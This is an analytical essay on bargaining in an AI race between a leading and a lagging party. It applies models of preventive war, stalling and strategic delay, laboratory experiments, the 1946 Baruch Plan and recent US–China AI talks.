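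In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Rather than give up, participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead.

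The evidence is fairly weak, however. The experiment did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did participants' attitudes to risk. They looked at race position only afterwards, and its effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. The more reliable result is that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. The unsafe option also cost participants nothing upfront, whereas a country that is behind in AI has to pay for chips. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether a lagging party will cut corners on safety than about whether it will spend money to catch up.

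Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model how the size of the gap affects a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. If small advances in AI bring little benefit by themselves, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out of the race if the laggard is far enough behind. If small advances bring more benefit, and being first to transformative AI matters a great deal, only a laggard close enough to be a threat can get a deal. When the rewards for being first are high, the parties may be able to avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

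Once the leader is so far ahead that the laggard could no longer race effectively, the leader has no reason to keep paying the laggard cash to stay out. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. In Stafford and Trager's model, shared knowledge works better because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing. This qualifies the case for yearly cash payments, because cash shifts power less than technology does and so does less to preserve the threat of racing that gives the leader a reason to keep paying.

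A lagging party may race just to remain worth negotiating with. This seems most likely when the gap is intermediate and more spending can still change what the leader will offer. A party that is almost level also hopes to win, while one that is very far behind may do better to look for another supplier. Whether China is close enough for its gap to count as intermediate depends on which measure of the American lead one trusts.

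### Telling racing from ordinary investment

Most spending on AI has nothing to do with negotiations. Companies spend to win customers, and governments spend to improve hospitals and strengthen defences. Spending counts as racing for bargaining position only if the party would not have spent the money had its share of the benefits already been fixed. Nobody can observe directly what the party would have done, but the two kinds of spending should differ in a few ways.

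A fallback improves the terms of a deal only if the other side knows about it. A party that is racing for a better share therefore has a reason to show negotiators what it has built, for example by inviting foreign officials to inspect a new computing cluster just before a round of talks. A party that hopes to overtake the leader in secret, or fears an attack on its programme, would rather hide it. Publicity aimed at customers is weak evidence of a bargaining motive, because companies advertise whether or not they want to influence negotiations.

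The timing of the lagging party's AI spending also helps show whether it is meant to improve its bargaining position. In the running example, the lagging party gains 45 from a stronger fallback only if it has that fallback when the parties set their shares. Spending for this purpose should rise before that date and fall soon after signing. Ordinary demand for AI does not follow the negotiation schedule, although a new chip or a change of government could coincidentally cause a similar jump.

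What the lagging party spends its money on may be better evidence. If it spends heavily to copy a model it could rent for much less, while neglecting the power supply and trained staff it would need under any arrangement, it is probably preparing for talks or for their failure. This spending is hard to interpret because failure is a real possibility. After the US government cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, a government could reasonably want its own model even if it never expected to negotiate over benefits.

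The leader can test why the lagging party is building by offering to fix the shares now. In the running example, the lagging party should accept any believable permanent share above 24.5, since stalling would leave it with a total of 245. If it accepts and then cancels its crash programme, the programme was probably meant to improve its bargaining position. If it accepts but keeps building, it may want independence for its own sake, or it may doubt that the leader will keep its word, especially if the leader has withdrawn access before.

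Subsidised exports are harder to interpret. A lagging party that gives away models in the countries where the leader earns most could be trying to lower the leader's fallback, as in Beccherle and Tirole's brinkmanship. It could also be looking for users or diplomatic support. China's offer of free AI to developing countries fits all of these motives. It would look more like brinkmanship if China concentrated the offer on the leader's best-paying markets and dropped it once the two sides had agreed on their shares.

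## Predicting whether the lagging party will turn to preventive pressure

A lagging party that cannot keep up may instead try to stop the leader's rise through sanctions, sabotage, threats or war. Whether it does depends partly on its forced payoff, which is what it can secure by coercion, net of the damage. A party with a poor peaceful fallback can still have a high forced payoff, for instance if it earns little from AI but could cripple the leader's data centres.

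### When no believable offer is enough

In the running example, an agreement yields 100 a year, which is worth 1,000 today. Suppose either side could fight to seize all of it, each would have a 50% chance of winning, and fighting would destroy 20% of the value. The winner would get 800, so each side's forced payoff is 400. The two payoffs add up to 800, so peace yields a surplus of 200.

Now suppose the leader's chance of winning will rise from 50% this year to 80% next year. Powell asks what the leader could credibly offer to prevent a fight this year.

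1. Next year the leader's forced payoff will be 640. It will not settle for less than that, so the lagging party can expect at most 360 from then on, worth 324 today.
2. This year the leader can hand over the whole 100.
3. The lagging party can therefore get up to 424 peacefully, compared with 400 by fighting, so a deal is possible.

If the leader's odds rise by 40 points instead, it could get 720 by fighting next year. The lagging party can then expect at most 280 from next year on, which is worth 252 today. Adding this year's 100 brings its total to at most 352, so the leader can't make a believable offer that matches the 400 the lagging party can get by fighting now.

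To write this as a formula, let *V* be the total value, *A* and *B* the present forced payoffs of the leader and the lagging party, *A′* the leader's forced payoff next year and *d* the discount factor. The most the lagging party can get peacefully is *V* − *dA′*. It fights if *B* is larger than that. Subtracting *A* from both sides and rearranging gives Powell's condition for conflict:

*dA′* − *A* > *V* − *A* − *B*

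The left side is the discounted rise in the leader's forced payoff, and the right side is the surplus from peace. A 30-point shift gives 576 − 400 = 176, which is less than the surplus of 200. A 40-point shift gives 648 − 400 = 248, which exceeds it. The two quantities are equal at a shift of about 33 points.

The condition applies to more than war. In his 2004 article, Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and political parties that lock in their policies by inefficient means. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of coups, for example, a poor majority governs during an economic crisis, when the rich could stage a coup. The poor would like to prevent it by promising years of low taxes. But once the economy recovers, a coup will no longer be feasible and the poor will want to raise taxes, so the rich seize power during the crisis.

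### Who is rising matters more than who is ahead

If the rising side has a 20% chance of winning today, a fight follows when that chance is about to rise by more than 30 percentage points. If it has a 60% chance, the threshold is about 34 points. The starting balance therefore makes little difference until the rising side's chance is already too high to rise that far, which in this example happens above 65%. A party that is far behind but no longer losing ground has little reason to fight, because waiting does not make its position worse.

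The same logic can lead the leader to attack. Suppose the lagging party is catching up so fast that the leader's chance of winning would fall from 80% today to 40% next year. The lagging party's forced payoff would then rise from 160 to 480. The discounted rise is 272, again more than 200, so the leader does better by fighting today. Export controls meant to stop a rival from catching up are a mild form of the same response.

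The 65% limit assumes that the leader would still have to fight next year, and that fighting would destroy 200 even if the leader was certain to win. A decisive strategic advantage might let the leader impose its terms without a fight. The leader's forced payoff would then be 1,000, and the lagging party could expect nothing beyond this year's 100. The lagging party would fight now if its own forced payoff was above 100, which requires only a 12.5% chance of winning. A party that fears such an advantage may therefore attack even when it will probably lose.

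### The cost of fighting

The threshold depends heavily on how much a fight destroys. The next table starts from even odds.

| Share of the total that a fight destroys | Rise in the leader's odds needed for conflict, discount factor 0.9 | The same for very patient parties |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 points | 5 points |
| 10% | 18 points | 11 points |
| 20% | 33 points | 25 points |
| 30% | No rise is large enough | 43 points |
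| 40% | No rise is large enough | No rise is large enough |

For very patient parties, the condition simplifies to

(rise in odds) × (1 − share destroyed) > share destroyed

The thresholds are lower because one year's benefits are tiny compared with those of all later years. Even giving the lagging party all of this year's 100 does little to make up for worse terms later.

Forms of coercion that involve small losses are therefore most likely to tempt a lagging party. If a cyberattack could settle the matter while losing only 5% of what is at stake, even a modest shift in the odds would be enough to make it worthwhile. A nuclear war would destroy far more than 30%, so a change in the odds alone could not make it worthwhile.

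### Stalling when a peaceful deal exists

Powell's condition identifies when no believable offer would be enough to keep the lagging party from turning to preventive pressure. Even when a sufficient offer exists, the leader may stall instead of making it.

In the running example, the lagging party gets 245 if the leader stalls for a year. With even odds and a fight that destroys 20% of what's at stake, it could expect to get 400 by force. So it would fight, even if the leader's odds were about to rise by only 30 percentage points and a peaceful deal was available. The leader would then average 400, instead of the 715 it expected from waiting.

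To prevent this, the leader would have to pay the lagging party at least 76 this year and 36 in each later year, which together are worth 400 to the lagging party. A permanent 40 a year would be worth the same if the leader kept paying it, but the lagging party would have no reason to believe it would, because next year the leader could secure the equivalent of 64 a year by force. Paying 76 and then 36 a year leaves the leader with 600, much more than it would get by fighting.

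The equal-surplus rule does not account for this because it depends only on the parties' fallbacks. With a 75/25 split from next year on, the lagging party would get only 325 even if the leader gave up the whole 100 this year. A leader that bases its offers on the rule alone may provoke a fight that it could have avoided with a concession well worth making.

But it is generous to assume that a party that is behind would have an even chance of seizing everything and that the fight would destroy only 20% of the value. If the fight destroyed more than 51%, the lagging party's payoff from using force would fall below 245, and it would accept the delay. The leader could then stall without provoking an attack, though stalling might still provoke a race.

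### Sabotage that only buys time

Powell's model assumes that force settles a dispute permanently. The winner of a war takes everything, and a successful coup ends the other side's hold on power. Most sabotage of an AI project would be much less decisive. A cyberattack that ruins a training run might delay the leader by some months, after which the same shift in power would begin again.

Suppose that sabotage keeps the fallbacks at 40 and 20 for one extra year, and they then move to 60 and 10 as before. The leader faces the same choice next year, so it stalls again. The lagging party gets 20 in each of the first two years and 25 a year after that, worth 240.5 today. This is slightly less than the 245 it would get without the sabotage, even before counting the cost of the operation, because the extra year does not bring a better deal.

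Sabotage becomes worthwhile if the lagging party can use the time it gains. If the extra year let it complete a programme that raised its later fallback by 10, it would get 30 a year instead of 25 once the parties signed. Its total would be 281, so it could spend up to 36 on the sabotage and the programme together. A lagging party may therefore both race and sabotage, since a delay is worth most to a party close to catching up.

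A lagging party that could repeat the sabotage every year would have a stronger threat. If the leader expected its fallback to stay at 40 for as long as it refused a deal, waiting would be worth 580 and signing a permanent 60/40 split would be worth 600, so it would sign. But the lagging party would have to keep the ability to sabotage after signing, or the leader could let its lead grow and then reopen the terms.

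*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a scenario in which countries hold back from provocative AI development because rivals could respond by launching cyberattacks, corrupting their models or, in extreme cases, destroying data centres and chip supply chains. The scenario is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. Both are hard for a lagging party, which has to notice an important advance before the leader can use it and keep its methods of attack working while the leader improves its defences.

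### Slow shifts can be dangerous too

Powell emphasises large, rapid shifts. Colin Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, argues that slow shifts can also cause war if they persist. Each year's change may be small enough to compensate for, but the declining side has to consider the whole series of changes.

Suppose a rising party has a 20% chance of winning today and gains 12 percentage points a year for five years, reaching 80%. A fight still destroys 20% of the total value of 1,000, so the declining party can expect 640 from fighting now. The one-year condition indicates peace in every year, because a 12-point rise is far below the threshold.

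Over five years, however, the payments would be worth only about 410 today, even if the rising party gave up everything. After that, the rising party would insist on the 640 it could get by force, leaving the declining party at most 360, worth about 213 today. The declining party can therefore get at most about 622 peacefully, less than the 640 it could get by fighting, so it fights now, while its odds are best.

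So a lagging party should consider how long the leader's rise is likely to last as well as its speed. If the Chinese government expected the American lead to keep growing for years, it would have more reason for preventive pressure than if it saw the recent growth as a temporary swing, even if its estimate of the present gap were the same.

### What the other side can see

Powell takes the shift in power as given. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that shifts large and fast enough to cause war usually result from a decision to build new military capabilities. According to Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, they point out that such investments take years to produce results. A stronger rival that can observe the investment can threaten to attack before the new weapons are ready, and this threat should deter the investment. War therefore requires uncertainty about whether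 the investment is taking place.

Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States could not be sure whether Saddam Hussein had an active nuclear weapons programme. He did not, but the Bush administration believed he did. On this account, a state with no weapons programme can still become the target of a preventive war because it cannot prove to its rival that it has none.

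The case is disputed. In the comments on Kocher's article, one reader quotes the political scientist David Lake, who asks where the uncertainty was if everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. Another cites reports that an intelligence source had told the administration there were none. These objections show that the administration may not have felt uncertain, but they weaken the underlying argument less. Leaders can confidently hold a false belief because nobody can observe the facts well enough to correct it.

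The argument applies to AI with mixed results. Large data centres are hard to hide, so a rival can see much of the investment in advance, but better training methods and secret models are much harder to observe. Companies also build AI to make money, whereas a nuclear weapons programme produces no income, so a threat must outweigh the commercial gains to deter the investment. The deterrence Debs and Monteiro describe works best when the state endangered by its rival's investment is the stronger one, while the lagging party in AI talks may be too weak to make the leader stop.

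More information can lead to conflict, as Powell shows with the example of Britain in the 1930s. British leaders made concessions while they were unsure how much Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became increasingly confident that his demands went further than they could accept, and they fought. Clear evidence of the leading party's plans could likewise push a lagging party into conflict if those plans were as threatening as it feared.

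### Other reasons to act early

A surprise attack can create a sudden shift in power on its own. Suppose that striking first raises a party's chance of winning by *f* and being struck first lowers it by the same amount. Powell shows that very patient parties cannot keep the peace if

2*f* × (1 − share destroyed) > share destroyed

A party that keeps talking gives the other side a chance to attack first, and it may lose more from this than it gains from the talks. If a fight would destroy 20% of what is at stake, this requires a party's chance of winning to be more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when it is struck first, for example 63% rather than 37%. If a fight would destroy only 5%, a 53% chance rather than 47% would be enough. The danger seems greatest in cyber operations, where surprise can matter a lot and the immediate damage may be small.

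Domestic politics can also make a government fight when its country would do better to settle. In Powell's model, the group in power cares about its own share of the country's income and its chance of staying in office. Suppose two evenly matched countries are dividing 100 units, and war would destroy 20% of the total. The group gets 80% of its country's income while in power and 20% otherwise. It expects a 40% chance of keeping power after a settlement, but 90% after a victorious war.

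The rival would concede up to 60 to avoid war. The group in power would expect 26.4 from that settlement and 29.6 from war, even though war would give its country as a whole only 40 on average. If victory raised the group's chance of keeping power to just 70%, it would expect 24.8 from war and would prefer to settle. Rulers who believe that a foreign AI lead threatens their hold on power may therefore take risks that make no sense for their country.

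The cost of keeping up can also motivate preventive pressure. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or some form of dictatorship. According to Powell, he wrote to his secretary of state that the country might then have to consider whether to start a war at the most favourable moment. He apparently thought deterrence would work but doubted that the United States could afford it for ever. A country that must spend more on AI each year just to stay level could reach a similar conclusion about stopping its rival.

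### Tests in the laboratory

Too few comparable wars have occurred to test these models well. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, studied the problem with students in Nanjing. Two players divided 10 tokens in each of two stages. In each stage the rising player made an offer, and the declining player either accepted it or fought. If they fought, each player lost 5 tokens, the winner took all 20 tokens, and the game ended. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage, but only a 30% chance in the second.

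Fighting in the first stage was worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most 10 tokens in that stage and had no reason to offer anything in the second. If both players cared only about expected earnings, the declining player should always fight in the first stage. The researchers then changed one condition at a time.

| Version of the game | Theory predicts | How often the declining player fought in the first stage |
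|---|---|---|
| Original | War | 56.6% |
| Declining player's first-stage odds are 70% | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player's second-stage offer is binding | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players can exchange messages beforehand | War | 28.9% |
| The same pair plays all 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | War | 71.8% |

Smaller shifts, binding offers and higher costs all made war less common, as the theory predicts. But the theory predicts a war rate of either 0% or 100%, and the observed rates were far from both. In the original game, almost half of the declining players avoided war, though the theory predicts that all of them would fight. When the smaller shift made a satisfactory offer possible, about two in five still fought.

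Part of the explanation is that rising players did not always offer enough. When they offered all 10 tokens in the first stage, the rate of war fell to 46.8% in the original game, 25.1% with the smaller shift, and 7.8% with a fighting cost of 9. But when fighting cost only 1 token, 65.2% of the declining players fought even after receiving the maximum offer. This suggests they were responding to what they could gain by fighting, not just rejecting offers they considered unfair.

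Messages reduced war more than binding offers did, although they did not change the payoffs. Abbink and colleagues found that pairs who could talk often agreed to split the total equally, by giving the declining player either all 10 tokens in the first stage or 5 in each stage. Declining players rejected an opening offer of 5 tokens 66.1% of the time without messages and 31.2% of the time with them. Yet the rising player's announced plan for the second stage had no detectable effect on whether the declining player fought, so messages probably did not work by making a specific promise believable.

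Surprisingly, binding offers did not raise the rising player's earnings, which averaged 3.6 tokens with them and 3.7 without. The declining player's earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8. Rising players often gave away more than they needed to, so the declining players received the whole benefit of the rising players' ability to commit. An AI leader that expected the same result would have little reason to bind itself.

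The experiment is better evidence about which conditions make preventive war more likely than about how often it will happen. Participants earned around $10 each and risked only part of that. Only the declining player could start a fight, and it began with much better odds than its opponent. The game therefore resembles a strong AI leader facing a rising challenger more closely than a lagging party facing a growing leader.

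Abbink and colleagues describe an experiment by Tingley (2011) that used an indefinitely repeated game. People fought more preventive wars when future rounds counted for more. This agrees with the theory, in which patient parties have lower thresholds.

Kai Quek combined experiments on the commitment problem with the case of Japan in 1941. An American oil embargo was draining Japan's fuel reserves, and the US Navy was growing faster than Japan's. Japanese leaders knew that their chances would be worse in a year or two, and they attacked. The case shows how pressure from a stronger country can create the fear of decline that leads to war. Chip export controls could have a similar effect if they make a lagging party expect a permanent disadvantage, although losing access to chips does not threaten to immobilise a country's armed forces as losing oil did.

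### Would states attack an AI project?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They consider the AI projects behind such a bid relatively easy to sabotage, and argue that the leading AI powers already deter one another in this way, a condition they call MAIM. If they are right, a leader cannot turn a growing lead into dominance simply by waiting.

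Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, are much more doubtful that states would go to war over AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the factors that create pressure for a preventive attack and apply them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed human abilities. Patell and Guest place the two groups at opposite ends of the debate about how likely preventive conflict is.

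The two accounts differ mainly in what they assume governments will believe. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that leaders will see superintelligence as a route to lasting dominance. Burdette and Demelash treat this as an open question and think the risk of attack depends on the answer. Clark (2025), summarising the RAND research in *Import AI 430*, writes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

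Patell and Guest break this belief into three parts. A rival would have to think that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to gain one, and that it would use that advantage to threaten the rival's survival. A government can be fairly confident of each part and still doubt that all three are true. If it gives each a 75% chance and treats them as independent, the combined chance is only 42%.

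Powell's condition can show how much confidence an attack would require. Suppose the two sides have even odds today. If all three beliefs are correct, next year the leader will be able to take the full 1,000 without a fight. Otherwise it will bargain as though the odds were still even. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lagging party attacks in the following cases:

| Share of the total that a fight destroys | Chance that all three beliefs are true must be above | Confidence required in each belief |
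|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 59% |
| 20% | 44% | 76% |
| 40% | 68% | 88% |
| 60% | 86% | 95% |
| 80% or more | No chance is high enough | Not applicable |

These figures suggest that the two groups also disagree less than it first appears. Hendrycks and colleagues consider covert sabotage as well as open attacks, and an operation that risks little can appeal to a government that is only moderately worried. A preventive war between nuclear powers requires near-certainty, if anything could justify it. Someone could therefore expect sabotage and still agree with RAND that war is unlikely.

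The figures also make sabotage look more attractive than it is, because they are based on the assumption that its effect is permanent. If it only delays the leader, the lagging party may have to repeat it many times, and each attempt risks retaliation, though less so if the leader cannot tell who was responsible. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, note that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could all remain covert, which weakens any threat to punish them.

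In the same collection, Fearon gives further reasons to doubt that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. An attacker hoping to disarm its rival could not test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If decision-makers accept this, the leading party's future forced payoff is well below 1,000, and a lagging party with nuclear weapons has much less to fear from waiting.

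Mueller replies that stability depends on what leaders believe, regardless of the technical facts. Even if a disarming first strike is impossible, a government that thinks its rival is close to being able to launch one could attack. Brundage also warns that such a government might feel compelled to strike first. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has built, and that a faster, more transparent race could be safer.

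Fearon's technical argument is convincing, but Mueller is right that it protects the leader only if the lagging party's government accepts it. That government may also blame the leading state for what private companies do. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw a sign of American state power in the success of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. An AI company that promises investors world-changing superintelligence could therefore alarm a foreign government, even if the company's own government has no plan to use the technology for coercion.

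Clark points out that anyone who advises governments about AI faces a dilemma, because telling policymakers how powerful the technology may become could make an attack more likely, while keeping quiet would leave them unprepared. Two papers propose alternatives to mutual threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues for restraint and assurance, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the United States more resilient without trying to win the race or slow it down.

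If the leader stalls, war is probably the least likely response, and covert sabotage is a more realistic concern. The danger is greatest when the lagging party still has a good chance of disrupting the leader's projects but expects to lose that chance soon. A leader that talks publicly about dominance while refusing to sign a deal encourages that expectation and gives the lagging party a reason to act while it still can.

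## Telling deliberate delay from other causes of slow talks

A lagging party that mistakes ordinary slowness for stalling may race against or sabotage a leader that was negotiating in good faith. Mistaking stalling for ordinary slowness is also harmful, because the lagging party loses 155 from a year of stalling in the running example. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, since a stalling leader can always claim that voters are not ready or that nobody can check compliance. But a leader whose claim is true should behave differently from one that is waiting for its lead to grow.

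### Delay that shows strength

A party may hold back an offer to show that waiting does it little harm. In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (1987), Anat Admati and Motty Perry model a seller who does not know how much a buyer values a good. The two take turns making offers, and each can take as long as it likes to reply. A buyer who values the good less also loses less by waiting, so after a long enough delay the seller infers that the buyer's valuation is low and accepts a lower price.

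The same reasoning applies to a variant of the running example in which the fallbacks never change. Suppose the lagging party's fallback is 20 and it cannot tell whether the leader's is 40 or 60. Under the equal-surplus rule, a leader with a fallback of 40 should get 60 a year, and a leader with a fallback of 60 should get 70. The weaker leader would therefore like to claim a fallback of 60. But it loses 20 for each year it holds out, while the stronger leader loses only 10. If the lagging party concedes 70 only after about three years and ten months, the weaker leader does no better by pretending than by taking 60 at once, but the stronger leader still gains by waiting.

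*Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1992) extends the idea to talks in which each side knows only its own position. The side that expects to gain more from a deal is more impatient, so it concedes earlier.

A leader that wants to prove its strength could let the other side test its models instead of delaying talks. If a leader refuses every chance to demonstrate its strength, it is probably not delaying for that reason, unless it fears giving away secrets.

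### Optimism that time will prove one right

Talks can also fail because both sides overestimate what they would get without a deal. Suppose the leader would actually get 40 a year and the lagging party 20, but they expect 65 and 40. Those expectations add up to 105, so no division of 100 satisfies both.

*Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) shows that optimism alone does not explain delay. If both sides' optimism would last long enough and they would learn nothing during the talks, they settle immediately or almost immediately. Their high expectations leave so few deals that both would accept that bargaining power hardly affects the terms, and neither side gains much by holding out.

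Long delays come from optimism combined with learning. Each side expects events to prove it right and persuade the other side, so both wait. In Yildiz's model, a party's bargaining power is its chance of making the next offer, and both sides revise their estimates as they see who makes the offers. Suppose each side initially expects to make 80% of the offers, and is as confident in that estimate as if it had already watched ten rounds. If each round of delay destroys 1% of the value, they settle after seven to 13 rounds, when another round would teach them too little to justify the loss. Both can work out in advance when they will settle, but neither will settle sooner because each expects better terms by waiting. Yildiz calculates that such parties can lose about 17% of what they are dividing.

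The best evidence comes from Watanabe's study of medical malpractice cases in Florida, which Yildiz summarises. On average, plaintiffs initially put their chance of winning in court at about 96%, while defendants put it at about 30%. The plaintiffs' actual chance was close to 50%. Watanabe inferred these beliefs by fitting a model to the timing and size of settlements, so they are less direct evidence than survey answers.

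Optimism and stalling differ in what the lagging party believes. In the running example, the leader is stalling, and both sides know that the fallbacks will move to 60 and 10. In a delay caused by optimism, the lagging party also thinks that waiting will help it. At least one side is then wrong, and new evidence about capability should bring them closer to a deal. If the same evidence confirmed that the lead was growing, it would make a stalling leader less willing to sign.

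### Agendas, politics and verification

Some talks are slow because the two sides came to discuss different things. *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining* (Acharya and Ortner, 2012) models two players with two issues, one of which they can settle only later. If each player cares more about a different issue, they may leave the first open until they can trade it for the second. But if the rules allow partial agreements, the players never leave an issue completely unresolved. Talks slowed by mismatched agendas should therefore still produce some partial deals.

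Domestic politics can also slow talks. A government that fears its legislature or a coming election will probably move forward after the vote or a change of officials, whether or not its lead has grown. It may also privately accept terms it rejects in public.

Difficulty in verification is the most respectable reason for delay, so it is also the easiest to use as a pretext. A party that sincerely worries about cheating should still accept the parts of a deal that need no checking, such as a cash payment or a telephone line. It should also try to solve the verification problem, for example by sending engineers to the talks and proposing trial inspections.

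### Tests for stalling

One test is to offer the leader an interim deal whose only drawback for the leader is its effect on later terms. Suppose a one-year deal at 60/40 would keep the lagging party's fallback at 20 next year, instead of letting it fall to 10. The leader would gain 20 this year, but its later share would be 70 instead of 75, a loss of 45 in present value. A stalling leader would therefore refuse, while a leader concerned only about verification or politics would have no reason to, provided the interim deal raised neither problem.

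Accepting an interim deal is much weaker evidence of good faith. If the deal leaves next year's fallbacks unchanged, a leader that is stalling should still take the 20 and keep postponing the permanent agreement.

Another test is to propose a reference date, so that the balance of strength on that date sets the shares no matter when the parties sign. If they choose this year, the shares stay at 60/40. Signing now is then worth 600 to the leader and waiting a year is worth 580, so the leader no longer has a reason to stall. Resistance to the proposal is suspicious but not conclusive, because a leader that expects honest delays may worry that its fallback will reach 60 before the talks end, when a share of 60 would gain it nothing. The test works better when the remaining work should take only a few months.

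A stalling leader should also become less eager to sign when it learns that its lead will grow. Under the waiting test, expected growth matters more than the size of the lead. In the running example, the leader signs next year, once the fallbacks have settled at 60 and 10. A leader that still refuses after its lead has stopped growing has some other reason for refusing.

| Cause of delay | Response to an interim deal that affects only later terms | Response to news that the lead will grow | What ends the delay |
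|---|---|---|---|
| Stalling | The leader refuses | The leader becomes less eager | The lead stops growing |
| Showing strength | The leader may refuse, since signing early looks weak | Little change if its strength was not in doubt | The other side is convinced |
| Optimism | Either side may accept | The lagging party lowers its demands | Expectations come together |
| Mismatched agendas | Both accept partial deals | Little change | Both issues are on the table |
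| Domestic politics | The leader accepts if the deal attracts little opposition | Little change | An election or new officials |
| Verification | The leader accepts what needs no checking | Little change | Better means of checking |

Talks can be slow for several reasons at once, and a larger lead may change a government's politics as well as its bargaining position. The tests are most useful when their results agree.

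### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, from uranium mines to reactors. Violators would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

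Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different order. States would first ban atomic weapons, then destroy existing stocks within three months of the ban taking effect. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The talks continued for more than two years without an agreement.

Here the lagging party was the one whose fallback was about to improve. Stalin set up a special committee to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Soviet scientists started their first reactor five days before the December vote and tested a bomb in August 1949.

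The Soviet Union used the time, but showing that it prolonged the talks to gain that time is much harder. Its programme was already under way, and an outright refusal would have left its scientists just as free to work. Open-ended talks might still have helped by making American preventive pressure less likely.

The tests give mixed results. Neither side offered an interim deal that would have left the other no worse off. Early inspections would have exposed the Soviet programme, and an early ban would have disarmed only the United States. The American plan came close to fixing a reference date, since it would have stopped Soviet work while the United States still had its bombs and knowledge. Soviet resistance to this is equally consistent with stalling and with fear of permanent inferiority under an authority its rivals would control.

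The Soviet Union's public position became more flexible as it came closer to having a bomb, the opposite of what we would expect if it was stalling. In June 1947 it proposed periodic inspections of atomic plants. In 1948 it stopped insisting that the ban on atomic weapons come before the treaty on controls, and suggested that both take effect together. American officials considered the inspections far too weak, and Stalin may have offered these changes because he expected a refusal.

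Optimism explains the Americans' conduct in the talks better than stalling does. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb, but it took four. Negotiators who expected a long monopoly had little reason to soften their terms. The United States also kept making bombs, and it tested two in the Pacific during the first weeks of the talks.

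Historians disagree about whether any offer could have succeeded. Barton Bernstein (1974), in *The Quest for Security*, argues that neither power would take the risks the other required for an agreement. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the report on which Baruch based his plan, later wrote that Baruch's demands about punishment were almost certain to make the Soviet Union refuse. David Holloway (1994), in *Stalin and the Bomb*, puts more weight on Stalin's determination to have his own bomb, which a more generous American policy would probably not have changed.

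If Holloway is right, Stalin would have preferred his own bomb to any agreement the United States might have offered, so the Soviet Union was not stalling in the sense used here. The difference matters for AI because negotiators cannot win over a party that wants the technology itself by offering a reference date or a better share.

Waiting eventually brought the Soviet Union better terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, which gave the Soviet Union the same status as the United States. But that outcome, 22 years later, is weak evidence of what Stalin intended in 1946.

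### Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted to lift export controls. The meeting produced no meaningful progress. The United States also rejected "chips for safety", the idea that it would ease chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

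That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that each side favoured this policy for its own reasons, so they had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement. A planned second round of the Geneva talks never took place. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) links the standstill to the start of the second Trump administration in early 2025.

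MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. At the Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. China's aims were less explicit. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, interprets Xi's approach as an attempt to extend the trade truce, buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls.

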